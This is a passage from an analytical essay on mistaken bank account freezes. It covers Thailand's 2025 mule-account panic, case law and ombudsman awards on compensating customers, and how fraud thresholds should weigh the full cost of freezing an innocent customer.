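where *p* is the chance of a freeze in a given week, *L* is what a freeze would cost her and *m* is the profit she gives up each week by taking only cash. Suppose *m* is 5,000 baht and *L* is 50,000. She should refuse transfers only if the chance of a freeze is above 10% a week. PromptPay, the national instant-payment system, has more than 80 million registrations, so 10,000 suspensions a week works out at roughly one for every 8,000. Even if merchants were a hundred times as exposed as everybody else, the chance would be little more than 1%, and the vendors in Chiang Mai were right to carry on.

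But if a freeze would destroy a business worth 500,000 baht, the threshold drops to 1%, and a cash-only sign starts to look prudent. The vendor also can't look up *p*, so she has to estimate it from the news, which that weekend was full of stories about shopkeepers whose accounts had been frozen.

### The repair

Officials held emergency meetings on Monday 15 September and announced changes the same day. Banks would release an innocent customer's account within four hours, or one working day at most, down from three to seven days. Pattaya Mail's *Thailand fast-tracks relief for innocent citizens hit by frozen bank accounts* reports that once a customer called a hotline, the bank would have two hours to check the case and report back. Staff would review cases in three sessions a day. Banks would also tell customers exactly how much money they were holding. The law already required banks to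 release the money after seven days unless the authorities issued a seizure order. MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025) adds that the central bank told banks to stop refreezing the same accounts, a change that would have helped the customer with the 860 baht.

The banks were to hold only the suspect sum, much as India's central bank has since proposed. The digital ministry insisted that this had always been the policy, but Thai Newsroom reported that some customers had lost the use of their entire accounts. A Bangkok doctor complained that nine of his accounts, including those that received his salary, had been frozen after a gang used his identity number to open an electronic wallet.

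A faster release and a smaller hold both reduce *L* in the formula, so they help even merchants who have never had a freeze by making it less risky to accept a stranger's transfer. An apology to the customers already affected would not have reduced that risk.

Officials also tried to reassure people by saying that only 11 of more than 100 cases reviewed on the Sunday led to a release, because most of the others had a direct link to the stolen money. But an innocent customer can have such a link, as when a fruit seller unknowingly sells a durian to a thief. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) gives a different reason for what seems to be the same figure, reporting that the hotline had received 100 complaints but could release only 11 accounts immediately because of "verification limitations". The share of innocent customers could therefore be far higher than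 11%.

Many callers never got a decision. About 1,300 people had asked the hotline for help, but only 300 had supplied the details it needed.

### Did people go back to digital payments?

Suan Dusit Poll's *Public Opinion on Mule Accounts* (2025) surveyed 1,154 people between 16 and 19 September, just after the repair was announced. Of these, 38.30% were highly concerned that a bank might freeze their account without their knowledge, and 57.89% said they were checking their transactions more often. But 61.87% still believed that banks and government agencies could protect innocent people.

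If the sample was roughly representative, about 20 million Thai adults were highly concerned, or about 2,000 for every account suspended the week before. Not all of their precautions were harmful, since checking transactions takes a few minutes and may catch a real theft. Without an earlier poll for comparison, the 61.87% doesn't measure how much trust the banks had lost.

People also withdrew 127 billion baht in banknotes in September, the highest monthly figure on record, according to The Nation's *BOT rebuts People's Party, says THB160 billion cash spike not vote-buying* (2026). A candidate for the opposition People's Party suggested that politicians were hoarding the money to buy votes in the February election. The central bank blamed the fear of freezes and said that payments had returned to normal from October. However, Thai Examiner reported that the bank's governor warned against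 tying the withdrawals to a single cause, though he pointed out that nobody yet knew the election date in September. Given the queues at the cash machines, fear of freezes is probably the main explanation, but it may not be the only one.

The payment figures support the claim of a quick recovery. PromptPay handled 2.16 billion transactions in September, still 10% more than a year earlier, according to Juspay's *PromptPay reshaping Thailand's financial landscape*. The daily average rose from about 72 million that month to about 77 million in December, based on the monthly total in Mastercard's *Real-time payments ignite Thailand as an economic force* (2026), and to about 81 million in March, based on the monthly total in Bangkok Bank's *Thailand’s Cashless Economy Enters a New Phase* (2026).

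The panic barely shows up in the national numbers. Even the record cash withdrawals were worth only about 3% of what people sent through PromptPay that month. Growth of 10% was at the low end of the 10–15% that Mastercard gives as normal, so there may have been a small dip. The totals also show little about individual shops. A restaurant that turned away customers without cash for a week in September did not recover those sales in October, even if every customer returned.

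Thai authorities continued the crackdown, closing more than 351,000 mule accounts between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). That is about 9,000 a week, close to the number suspended in the week before the panic, although a closure is not the same as a suspension. People evidently returned to digital payments while the authorities were still acting against suspicious accounts. Faster releases and smaller holds may have been enough to bring them back, or the story may have dropped out of the news.

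Some newer proposals would again make mistakes more harmful. Under draft rules that Thairath Online reported in 2026, once the authorities identify someone as the owner of a mule account, every bank in the country would suspend all of that person's accounts. Some high-risk accounts would be frozen before any victim had complained. The rules would make it harder for criminals to move stolen money between banks, but they would also defeat an innocent customer's main precaution, which is keeping some savings at a second bank.

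## How courts and ombudsmen value harm after a bank corrects its mistake

After a bank corrects its mistake, the customer can still claim compensation for the harm that remains. English courts have valued such harm since the nineteenth century, mostly in cases about bounced cheques. Lawyers call it *wrongful dishonour* when a bank refuses a payment it was obliged to make.

The best-known modern example is *Kpohraror v Woolwich Building Society*, which the Court of Appeal decided on 30 November 1995. Udele Kpohraror had described himself as a self-employed exporter and importer when he opened his account with the Woolwich, a savings and mortgage lender. On 9 September 1991 he wrote a cheque for £4,550 to a wholesaler, with about £4,800 in the account. The Woolwich refused to pay the cheque the next day, falsely giving the reason "Cheque reported lost".

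Accounts differ slightly on when the bank corrected its mistake. E-lawresources, a teaching site for law students, dates the correction to a day after the refusal. According to a law report in the Independent, *Bank must pay damages for 'bouncing' cheque* (Magrath, 1996), the Woolwich admitted its error on the day it refused the cheque and gave Kpohraror a replacement. He took this to the wholesaler the next morning, and the wholesaler released the goods, a consignment of cosmetics for Nigeria.

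A junior judge awarded him £5,550 plus interest, more than the value of the cheque, for the injury to his credit. The Woolwich admitted breaking its contract but argued that it should pay only a token sum. The Court of Appeal upheld the full award, which compensated him partly for the discreditable reason the Woolwich had given and included a small allowance for his reputation in Nigeria.

### Why the court presumed damage

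Kpohraror didn't have to name anyone who had lost confidence in him. That would have been hard, because a supplier who hears about a bounced cheque may ask for cash next time without explaining why. English courts had long considered a wrongly refused cheque so obviously harmful to a trader that he could recover a substantial sum without proving a particular loss.

Customers who were not traders got much less help. In 1884 a court held that a farmer was not a trader, and in 1917 a jury awarded a customer only nominal damages for the harm to his reputation. In *Gibbons v Westminster Bank Ltd* (1939), the judge held that a non-trader had to plead and prove the injury to his credit.

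The House of Lords had endorsed the traders' rule in *Wilson v United Counties Bank Ltd* (1920), although that case did not involve a refused cheque. Major Wilson left England for active service early in the First World War and put his bank in charge of his already precarious business affairs. He went bankrupt. A jury found that the bank had failed to supervise the business or take reasonable steps to protect his credit. It awarded about £45,000 for the damage to his business and estate, and £7,500 for the damage to his credit and reputation. The Lords gave the £45,000 to his bankruptcy trustee and the £7,500 to Wilson.

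One of the judges, Lord Atkinson, added that a wrongdoer may still be liable even if the victim's reasonable efforts to limit the harm make it worse. This would help the tenant if her bank objected to paying the $45 in charges on the money she borrowed for food.

By 1995 the distinction between traders and everyone else was out of date. In Kpohraror's case, Lord Justice Evans said that ordinary people also needed good credit for mortgages and hire purchase, and that central registers now recorded their credit histories. He therefore presumed "some damage" in every case. He called this a presumption of fact, so a bank could probably still try to prove that a particular customer had suffered none.

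The presumption covers residual harm that a customer can rarely document, such as a landlord's lower opinion of a tenant. But a court still has to set an amount, and the £5,550 is better read as a judgment about what was reasonable than as a measurement of what Kpohraror lost.

### Lost business and the date of the contract

Kpohraror also claimed £57,185 for lost business but received none of it. The sum covered a claim against him by his Nigerian buyer, his loss from selling the goods elsewhere, and various other lost profits.

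The Court of Appeal relied on *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a mill's owners claimed lost earnings from a carrier that was late in delivering part of their machinery for repair. Under the rule from that case, a party that breaks a contract must pay for losses that arise naturally from the breach, or that both sides could reasonably have had in mind when they made the contract. Evans preferred to start with what both sides knew at that time. The Woolwich knew that its customer called himself an exporter and importer, but it had no reason to think that a short delay in paying one cheque might lose him an international sale.

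The contract for a bank account may date from many years before the mistake. Suppose the tenant opened her account as a student living with her parents. An AI agent that scans her recent payments can detect that she pays a landlord $1,500 on the first of every month. If a court considers only what the bank knew when she opened the account, it won't take those rent payments into account. She could probably still recover the $75 late fee, since late fees are an ordinary result of missed payments, but compensation for an eviction would be harder to claim. A bank that estimates harm from what a court would make it pay will leave out some losses that its own agent could predict.

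A bank can be liable for business lost through its mistake if the loss was foreseeable. In *Jackson v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2005), a bank mistakenly sent an importer's main customer documents that revealed the importer's profit margin. The customer then bypassed the importer and bought the goods directly. The House of Lords allowed damages for several years of lost profits. A bank handling trade documents could easily foresee how a buyer would use that information, and the buyer would still know the margin after any correction.

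### Stricter proof in America and South Africa

American law has no presumption of damage. Section 4-402 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, makes a bank liable for wrongful dishonour but limits the customer to "actual damages proved". The drafters rejected the traders' rule. Damages can include consequential losses, such as those from an arrest after a shop reports the customer for passing a bad cheque.

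Under this section Kpohraror would have got nothing for his credit without evidence that it had suffered. But his claim for lost business might have done better, because the question would have been whether the refusal was a sufficiently direct cause of the loss, and not what the bank knew when he opened his account. American law is harsher on losses that are real but hard to document, and can be more generous with a large loss that comes with a paper trail. (The section was written with cheques in mind, and separate federal law governs most electronic payments by consumers.)

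South Africa has a presumption, but it is narrower than England's. Two months before the decision on Kpohraror, a court in Natal ruled on a claim by Budree, an attorney. According to vLex's *First National Bank of South Africa Ltd v Budree* (1996), she said her bank had refused a cheque on her clients' trust account although the account held enough money to pay it. The payee, another law firm, sued her and reported her to the Law Society. She claimed 50,000 rand for insult, humiliation and damage to her professional reputation.

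The judge held that a customer could recover only financial loss for this kind of breach of contract. If credit is essential to the customer's business, the court must presume that the refused cheque caused such a loss, and must estimate the amount even if the customer can't. The bank may try to disprove the loss, because otherwise, the judge reasoned, it might have to compensate a customer who had no credit to lose. Budree had claimed for humiliation and hurt feelings, which would have required a separate kind of claim with stricter requirements, such as proof of intent.

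| | Injury to credit | Lost business |
|---|---|---|
| England | Courts presume some damage for any customer | The customer recovers it if both sides could have expected it when they made the contract |
| United States (section 4-402) | The customer must prove it | The customer recovers it if the refusal was a sufficiently direct cause |
| South Africa | Courts presume a financial loss if credit is essential to the customer's business, but the bank can disprove it | The customer recovers it if both sides could have expected it |

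The tenant would therefore do best in England. She could prove her $120 in fees and charges in all three countries, but only an English court would presume that the bounced rent payment had also damaged her credit. The English presumption seems closest to the facts, since a missed payment on a tenant's record can make her lose an apartment whether or not she runs a business.

### When the bank had to wait

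The Woolwich had no good reason to refuse Kpohraror's cheque. Suspicion of money laundering is a good reason, and in Britain it can defeat the customer's whole claim even if the suspicion was wrong.

In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (Supperstone, 2012), Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, and his wife sued HSBC's British private bank for more than $300 million over four delayed transfers. In September 2006 Shah told HSBC to send about $28.8 million back to his bank in Geneva. HSBC suspected the money came from crime, reported this to the Serious Organised Crime Agency and asked for permission to make the transfer. It made the payment 13 days after his instruction. Two later transfers took nine and five days.

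Shah blamed most of his losses on the delay of a $7,282.50 payment that he owed to a former employee in Zimbabwe. HSBC told Shah only that it was complying with its "statutory obligations". The former employee threatened to sell goods he was keeping for Shah, and told the Zimbabwean police that Shah was suspected of money laundering. Shah cancelled the payment three days after ordering it, but within another week the police had searched his home and office.

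Zimbabwe's central bank then asked him what investigations he was facing, but he couldn't say. He alleged that the Zimbabwean authorities moved his investments into low-yielding bonds, froze them and then seized them. By his account, a delay to one small payment led to a loss about 41,000 times the size of the payment.

HSBC won even though, by the time of the trial, both sides accepted that the money in Shah's accounts was not criminal. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a banker who suspects that money is criminal risks prosecution for moving it without permission. At the time, the agency had seven working days to respond to a request for permission, and if it refused, the bank had to wait up to 31 more days. Telling the customer could also be a crime if it was likely to prejudice an investigation.

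Shah's contract had no written term that let HSBC delay a payment for this reason. Supperstone ruled that the term was implied, although the lawyers had found no precedent for it. Shah's lawyer objected that such a term would protect a careless bank. Supperstone answered that Parliament had already balanced customers' interests against the fight against money laundering, and that the contract had to reflect that balance. He dismissed the claim on 16 May 2012. HSBC did not have to pay for losses caused by its refusal to make payments while it waited for consent, according to CMS's *Banks' obligations to customers are subject to money laundering reporting requirements*. It also did not have to tell Shah what it had reported, according to a case note by the LCCSA (2012), an association of criminal defence solicitors in London.

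Shah's lawyer had told the court that the case was essentially about who should bear the loss when a bank fails to make an innocent customer's payment. Since this ruling, customers in Britain usually bear that loss, provided that the bank's suspicion was genuine.

To have a suspicion, the bank need only think there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the money is criminal, though a vague feeling of unease is not enough. In effect, HSBC's record of an old suspicion also held up new payments, much as a copied fraud marker might. Michael Wigley, the HSBC employee responsible for reports to the agency, said that the last two delays happened solely because of his first two reports. Nobody had found anything new to suspect, and the agency had already let the $28.8 million go.

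Supperstone also decided that Wigley's suspicion was the one that counted, and accepted that Wigley had formed his own view of the facts before each report. If an AI agent freezes an account because of a score and no employee ever forms a suspicion, the bank may not be able to use HSBC's defence. An employee who approves the agent's reports without thinking might not help either, because it would be hard to say he suspected anything.

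### What the ombudsman pays for

Few people with a $120 loss will go to court. In Britain they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. According to i-law's *Insurance Law and the Financial Ombudsman Service*, it can compensate them for distress, inconvenience and damage to reputation "whether or not a court would". English courts rarely award anything for distress over a broken contract, so for many customers the ombudsman is the only way to get compensation for two weeks of worry.

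Financial Ombudsman Service's *Compensation for distress or inconvenience* sets out rough bands:

| Award | Typical effect of the mistake |
|---|---|
| An apology, or less than £100 | A one-off slip with minimal impact, quickly corrected |
| £100 to £300 | Some distress or inconvenience, lasting days or weeks |
| £300 to £750 | Considerable distress or disruption, usually lasting weeks or months |
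| £750 to £1,500 | Substantial distress or serious disruption, often over many months |
| £1,500 to £5,000 | Sustained distress or severe disruption, typically for over a year; irreversible effects belong near the top |
| Over £5,000 | The most extreme cases |

These sums are paid on top of compensation for any financial loss, which is limited to £445,000 in recent cases, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Understanding compensation*. Even a short mistake can move a case into a higher band if its effects are serious. If the tenant had banked in Britain, she would probably have received £100 to £300 for the two-week freeze, plus a refund of her fees and charges.

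The Financial Ombudsman Service looks at how a mistake affected the particular customer. Its *Understanding compensation for distress or inconvenience* gives the example of two banks that each send a customer's statement to the wrong address. Susan's neighbour gives her the statement unopened. Roland's statement goes to his father, who opens it and tells the family about Roland's finances, which starts an argument. Roland would probably get more compensation than Susan, although the banks made the same mistake.

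The ombudsman normally won't make a bank compensate a customer for what a third party did. For example, an insurer that mishandles a burglary claim must pay for the extra upset it caused, but not for the upset of the burglary itself. The burglar acted independently of the insurer, whereas Roland's father, also a third party, was reacting to the bank's mistake. A landlord who charges a late fee after a bank freezes a tenant's account is more like Roland's father.

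The ombudsman also won't necessarily hold a bank responsible for a whole chain of events, and tries to identify the effects that flow directly from the original error. A late fee is one step from the freeze, while an eviction after seven weeks is several. The ombudsman may also reduce an award if the customer could have limited the harm herself, so the bank could argue that the tenant should have borrowed from her brother or asked the landlord for more time.

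A complaint to the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman involved harm that changing the bank's record afterwards would not have undone. A customer, Mrs M, made two payments by telephone to a man named J. The HSBC agent entered "Mother" as the payment reference, most likely after mishearing her say "don't bother". J, who was on bad terms with his family, rang his mother to thank her for the money. This caused arguments, for which the family partly blamed Mrs M. HSBC apologised and offered her £500. The second payment was for £100, so a check based on transaction size would have rated the mistake as trivial.

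The ombudsman doesn't use an hourly rate to value the time a customer spends sorting out a mistake, because it regards everyone's time as equally valuable. The plaintiffs' expert in the Bank of America case also valued everyone's time equally, using the minimum wage. But the ombudsman does count wages lost through unpaid leave as a financial loss.

The ombudsman can compensate a limited company for inconvenience or damage to its reputation, but not for distress, because a company can't feel it. Nor can the ombudsman compensate the company's owner for their own distress. A sole trader, however, can receive compensation personally. If a bank froze a kettle shop's account by mistake, the award could therefore depend on whether the owner had set up a company.

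### Losses paid and refused

The four cases in this table show how much of the harm a customer describes can go uncompensated. The ombudsman decided the two fraud-marker cases, and the courts decided the other two.

| Customer | What went wrong | Paid | Claimed but not paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kpohraror | The Woolwich refused a good cheque and replaced it within a day | £5,550 for injury to credit | £57,185 for lost business, which the Woolwich could not have foreseen |
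| Ms A | Monzo filed a fraud marker and removed it after seven months | £500 | Rejected credit applications, because nobody has a right to credit |
| TSB's business customer | TSB filed a fraud marker by mistake | £1,000 | A lost credit line, because he could not definitively link it to the marker; he wanted £20,000 |
| Shah | HSBC delayed transfers of money that turned out not to be criminal | Nothing | More than $300 million, because HSBC had to wait for permission |

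These rulings are about who should pay for a loss, and none of the refusals required a finding that the loss hadn't happened. Kpohraror may well have lost his Nigerian sale. A rule that leaves large losses with the customer can still be sensible, because banks that had to pay for every lost deal would have to charge all their customers for the risk.

The awards are also hard to reconcile. Kpohraror got £5,550 for a problem that lasted about a day, while Ms A got £500 for one that lasted seven months and led other firms to close her accounts. It's difficult to believe that his problem did ten times as much harm as hers. In the ombudsman's bands, his award would be among those for the most extreme cases, even before adjusting for three decades of inflation. The court was valuing a businessman's credit, while the ombudsman mainly values what a customer has gone through, which may explain part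 of the difference.

Even a customer whose account is closed through plain mistaken identity may receive little compensation. The ombudsman's examples of awards of £100 to £300 include the case of Geraldine, whose bank closed her account when it meant to close her twin sister's.

Sometimes a bank admits an error that has little to do with the customer's main complaint. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4600897*, Mr and Mrs G complained about Intelligent Finance, which had decided in 2023 to close all its customers' bank accounts. The bank accepted that it had sent their notice to an old address. But the ombudsman found the closure itself fair, because the bank had commercial reasons and its terms allowed closure with at least 30 days' notice. On that reasoning, the couple could expect compensation for finding out late but not for losing the account.

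The ombudsman can direct a bank to keep an account open or reopen one, as well as award money, as the newsletter FIN. notes in its report on a letter from the FCA. For a customer who would struggle to find another bank, that could be worth more than any of the sums in the table.

### Complaints about closed accounts

Complaints about account closures, or "de-banking", are the main source of British figures on this kind of dispute. The Treasury Committee (2024), a committee of MPs, reports that the ombudsman received 3,858 of these complaints in the year to the end of March 2024, 44% more than the year before and 69% more than in 2020/21. Complaints from businesses rose faster, from 367 to 666 in a year. The ombudsman ruled for the customer in 36% of cases, compared with 27% or less in each of the three previous years.

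The numbers come from a letter that the ombudsman's chief executive, Abby Thomas, sent to the committee on 5 April 2024 (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2024). *Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco* (Kubiak, 2024) quotes more of it. The ombudsman thought that banks might have changed their behaviour, but that media interest had probably also encouraged people to complain. Newspapers had given heavy coverage in the summer of 2023 to the politician Nigel Farage's accusation that the private bank Coutts had closed his account because of his views.

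Less than a fifth of the complaints (705 of 3,858) were about what the ombudsman calls restricted closures, which involve concerns about financial crime or money laundering, or a politically exposed person, such as a senior politician. This was almost three times as many as in 2020/21. Thomas wrote that many other complaints arose because an account was inactive, the customer had not given enough information for a standard check, or the bank had commercial reasons for closing the account. Most of these complaints are therefore weak evidence of how often fraud filters flag innocent people.

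The FCA's *UK payment accounts access closures update* found that banks' most common reasons by far for refusing, suspending or closing accounts were inactivity and concerns about financial crime. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, gave City A.M. similar reasons and said that banks close accounts only after extensive review (*Business 'debanking' complaints nearly double in a year*).

A group of MPs concluded that banks were closing accounts more because of cost and reputation than to fight crime, according to City A.M.'s *‘Debanking’ driven more by cost and reputation than tackling financial crime*. They pointed out that the National Crime Agency had recorded only 341 disruptions of fraud in 2021, while banks had closed nearly 350,000 accounts. The comparison is weak evidence, because closing an account can prevent a fraud without the agency hearing of it.

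In their other example, an unnamed bank closed 40 accounts over fraud concerns in a year but submitted only five reports of suspicious activity. Bankers who suspect money laundering have to report it, as HSBC did with Shah. Unless some reports covered several accounts, the bank either failed to report real suspicions or closed accounts on weaker grounds. IBTimes UK's *Top US Banks Had Policies That Could Restrict Customers* (2026) reported in October that a US regulator had found policies at nine large banks that may have restricted services because of customers' political or religious views or lawful business activities. A customer who loses an account under such a policy has a grievance, but the bank's software may have worked as the bank intended.

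The ombudsman's regular statistics don't show whether complaints about account closures have kept rising, because they group closures with all other current-account complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* reports 32,900 current-account complaints in 2025/26, up from 30,600 in 2023/24. But 18,900 of the 2025/26 complaints concerned fraud and scams, where customers often want the bank to refund stolen money. Another 8,900 current-account complaints followed between April and June 2026, half of them about fraud and scams.

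Complaints from business customers show why the product totals are a poor substitute. Their complaints about current accounts rose by 32% in 2025/26, to 2,800. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) attributes the rise largely to one big bank changing a product, although it could be mistaken for a continuation of the earlier surge.

Compensation may also become harder to get. The same report describes a bill that the government introduced in May 2026. The bill would require the ombudsman to find that a firm acted fairly if it met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules, as the FCA intended them. An innocent customer whose bank followed those rules when it froze her account could then be in much the same position before the ombudsman as Shah was in court.

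### What awards can measure

Very few account closures lead to a complaint to the ombudsman. O'Donnell (2026), in *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*, reports 408,000 closures in 2023/24, which would mean about one complaint for every 106 closures. A researcher quoted in the article assigns the figures to different years, which would make the ratio about one in 82. The ratio is lower for small businesses. Eight large banks closed almost 142,000 small business accounts in a year, and the ombudsman received 666 complaints from businesses, or about one for every 213 closures.

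Many of the others had no reason to complain because their accounts were dormant. Some settled with their bank, which customers must approach first, and Thomas believed that only a small proportion of complaints went further. Others may not know that they can go to the ombudsman, since only 54% of the public are aware of it. FIN.'s *Debanking complaints spike* reports that MPs had asked why so few small firms complained, and that the ombudsman resolved just 467 closure complaints from eligible small businesses that year.

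The people who complain are probably not typical. Suppose a bank mistakenly freezes 1,000 accounts. The freeze costs 900 of the customers £20 each and the other 100 customers £1,000 each. The total harm is £118,000, or £118 per customer. Suppose also that 1% of those who lost £20 complain, and 10% of those who lost £1,000. That makes 19 complaints, with an average loss of about £536 and a total of £10,180. Somebody who saw only the complaints would overestimate the average harm by a factor of about 4.5, but miss more than 90% of the total.

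The total awarded is smaller still, because customers aren't compensated for losses they can't prove. In this example, if half the complainants who lost £1,000 had thrown away their receipts, the proven losses would fall to £5,180. A low award may therefore mean that the harm was small, that the customer kept poor records, or that the law made her bear the loss.

The ombudsman's 36% uphold rate for closure complaints doesn't measure the banks' error rate either. "Upheld" means the ombudsman changed the outcome in the customer's favour. A customer whose bank closed her account for good reasons but sent the letter to the wrong address may win. If a bank admits a serious mistake and makes a fair offer before the ombudsman gets involved, the ombudsman may have nothing to change. TSB's customer with the mistaken fraud marker seems to be an example, since the ombudsman left the bank's £1,000 offer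 unchanged.

Outsiders often can't tell whether the bank made a mistake. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5484576*, the ombudsman held that TSB did not have to tell a business customer exactly why it had closed the account, and kept some of TSB's evidence confidential. In another of the service's decisions, *DRN 5920699*, Miss O wanted to know why HSBC no longer wanted her as a customer, and an investigator concluded that HSBC didn't have to do anything more. Some of this secrecy has good reasons, including the law against tipping off criminals. But it means that an innocent customer may never learn that a filter flagged her by mistake, and so may never claim for the losses that followed.

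The decisions are much better evidence of what kinds of loss occur than of how common or large those losses are. A bank that reads a few dozen of them will learn to look for rejected credit applications, lost suppliers and family quarrels, none of which appear in its account records. To find out how often these happen, it would have to contact a random sample of the customers whose accounts it had mistakenly frozen, including those who never complained.

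## Estimating the full cost before acting

Courts and ombudsmen assess the cost of a mistaken account freeze long after it happens. A bank, or an AI agent working for it, often has to act within minutes of a fraud flag, before anyone knows whether the customer is innocent. It can still compare the cost of freezing an innocent customer's account with the cost of letting a fraud through. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes the standard method, which is to multiply the cost of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each possible action, and choose the action with the lowest total.

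Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *L* the loss that a freeze would prevent if there is fraud, and *H* the full cost of freezing an innocent customer. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*, and freezing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*. Freezing is therefore cheaper than doing nothing only when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

If a mistaken freeze costs as much as the theft, the bank should freeze only when fraud is more likely than not. If the theft would cost 99 times as much as a mistaken freeze, a 1% chance of fraud is enough. As Elkan points out, it can make sense to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

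The rule works only if *p* is a true probability, and fraud scores often aren't. Because fraud is rare, developers often train their software on samples with extra fraud cases. Suppose half of the accounts in the training sample were fraudulent and the software gives an account a score of 90%. If only one in 1,000 accounts is fraudulent in practice, the same evidence implies a probability of about 0.9%. Elkan gives a formula for this conversion, but it requires an up-to-date fraud rate.

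A threshold that was right last year can lead to larger losses when rates change. Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, tested money-laundering filters on Bitcoin transactions while the illicit share fell from 14.3% to 5.3%. Thresholds chosen on past data often led to about twice the losses of the best threshold in hindsight, or more. The excess losses came mainly from the outdated thresholds, not from any decline in the software's ability to rank transactions by risk.

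Costs have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a German loan dataset whose cost table assigns a cost to turning away a good borrower but none to turning away a bad one, even though the bank has the same cash in both cases. The bank can count the profit on a good loan as a gain from lending or as a loss from refusing, but not as both. For a freeze, a convenient baseline is an ordinary day with no fraud and no freeze, when everyone's cost is zero.

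### The three parts of *H*

The cost of a mistaken freeze consists of handling, temporary hardship and expected residual harm:

*H* = handling cost + hardship + the sum of all *q*ᵢ*R*ᵢ

Each *R*ᵢ is a residual loss, such as an eviction, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that the freeze causes it. In this invented example, a freeze would prevent a $500 theft:

| What the bank counts | *H* | Freeze only if *p* is above |
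|---|---|---|
| $5 for handling the case | $5 | 1% |
| Handling, plus $150 for hardship | $155 | 24% |
| Both, plus a 2% chance of a $20,000 loss | $555 | 53% |

These differences are large enough to change whether a filter is worth using. The hypothetical filter described earlier flagged 90 guilty accounts and 999 innocent ones. If each freeze of a guilty account prevents a $500 theft, the filter prevents $45,000 of losses. The mistaken freezes cost about $5,000 if we count only handling, so the filter appears worthwhile. At $555 each, they cost about $554,000, far more than the losses the filter prevents.

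The $150 for hardship equals the minimum that Wells Fargo had to pay customers whose accounts it froze. It is a rough benchmark, since a settlement doesn't measure what people went through. The 2% is harder to know and matters more. At 1% the threshold would be 42%, and at 5% it would be 70%. Anywhere in that range, though, the agent should leave an account alone if the chance of fraud is 10% and prefer a freeze to doing nothing if it is 90%. The estimate of *H* affects the choice only for accounts in between, which are worth a phone call or a human decision.

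Handling is usually the smallest part of *H*, but very small payments are an exception. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, covers traffic with a median payment of 0.7 cents. If a human review costs $1, fraud checks on the test traffic cost $138 to protect $18 of payments. Reviewing such payments one by one makes no sense, so a person should wait until enough evidence has built up and then review the agent making them.

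### Whose costs researchers count

Most published fraud research counts only the firm's costs. The cost assigned to a false positive is usually the administrative cost of dealing with it, according to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020). *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) uses a fixed sum for investigating a payment and contacting the cardholder, €10 in its example, but mentions that a bank could instead use a cost that varies with the friction the cardholder experiences. *Stacked Generalizations in Imbalanced Fraud Data Sets using Resampling Methods* (2020) also uses the handling cost, and sets the cost of a missed fraud at 100 times that amount.

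Other researchers also count lost income. The BBVA study assumes that half of wrongly blocked purchases go through on a second try and counts the bank's lost fee on the rest. In credit scoring, *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) treats the lender's lost profit as the cost of wrongly rejecting a borrower. Bourla (2026), in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, gives a false positive 13 times the weight of a missed fraud, because a wrongly refused customer may take years of business elsewhere.

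The table shows how likely fraud must be, under each set of costs, to justify blocking a payment of 500 in the study's currency.

| Source | Cost of blocking a legitimate payment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* | A 1.75% fee on half of the amount | 0.9% |
| *Stacked Generalizations in Imbalanced Fraud Data Sets using Resampling Methods* | One-hundredth of a missed fraud | 1% |
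| Höppner and colleagues | €10 for handling | 2% |
| Bhatt and Sharma | One-tenth or one-twenty-fifth of a missed case | 9% or 4% |
| Elkan | $20 for annoying the customer, plus a lost 2% margin | 5% |
| Zeimarani and colleagues | R$50 plus 2% of the amount | 11% |
| Bourla | 13 times a missed fraud | 93% |

The thresholds range from under 1% to 93%, mostly because researchers chose different costs. Bhatt and Sharma say the true costs are rarely observable, and Zeimarani and colleagues list their cost figure as an assumption. Their figure is the only one in the table described as harm to the customer.

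The future business a company loses from a customer is a poor measure of how much she suffered. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. The system includes a cost of "friction", defined as a fall in the customer's lifetime value or the price of a coupon. Someone who loses her apartment but keeps shopping at Amazon would add nothing to that cost, while a mildly annoyed shopper who switches to a rival would add a lot. Bank of America's benefit cardholders had little choice of bank, so freezing their cards had a low cost by this measure.

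The BBVA study shows how putting a low price on wrongly flagged payments leads to more of them. The researchers first set their model to catch 89% of frauds, and it wrongly flagged 53,592 payments. After they adjusted it to account for the amounts at stake, it wrongly flagged 133,254, but the bank's estimated total cost fell by about €423,000 because the model missed fewer expensive frauds. That is a saving of about €5.30 for each additional mistake. If a wrong decline cost the average customer more than that, the adjustment did more harm than good, leaving aside any unrefunded losses to fraud victims. The researchers cited an industry survey in which 32% of shoppers whose cards were declined stopped using that merchant.

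Incentives may explain part of this. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a firm that deters cheating through checks and penalties. Would-be cheats respond only to the expected penalty, so a 1% chance of losing $10,000 deters them as much as a 10% chance of losing $1,000. But the checks sometimes catch honest people. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who cares about everyone prefers lighter penalties and more checking. The model concerns people who fake information on applications, but a bank has a similar choice between hiring more investigators and closing accounts on thin evidence.

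### Freeze, hold or do nothing

The threshold formula compares a freeze only with doing nothing, and a bank usually has other options. For any action *a*, the expected cost is

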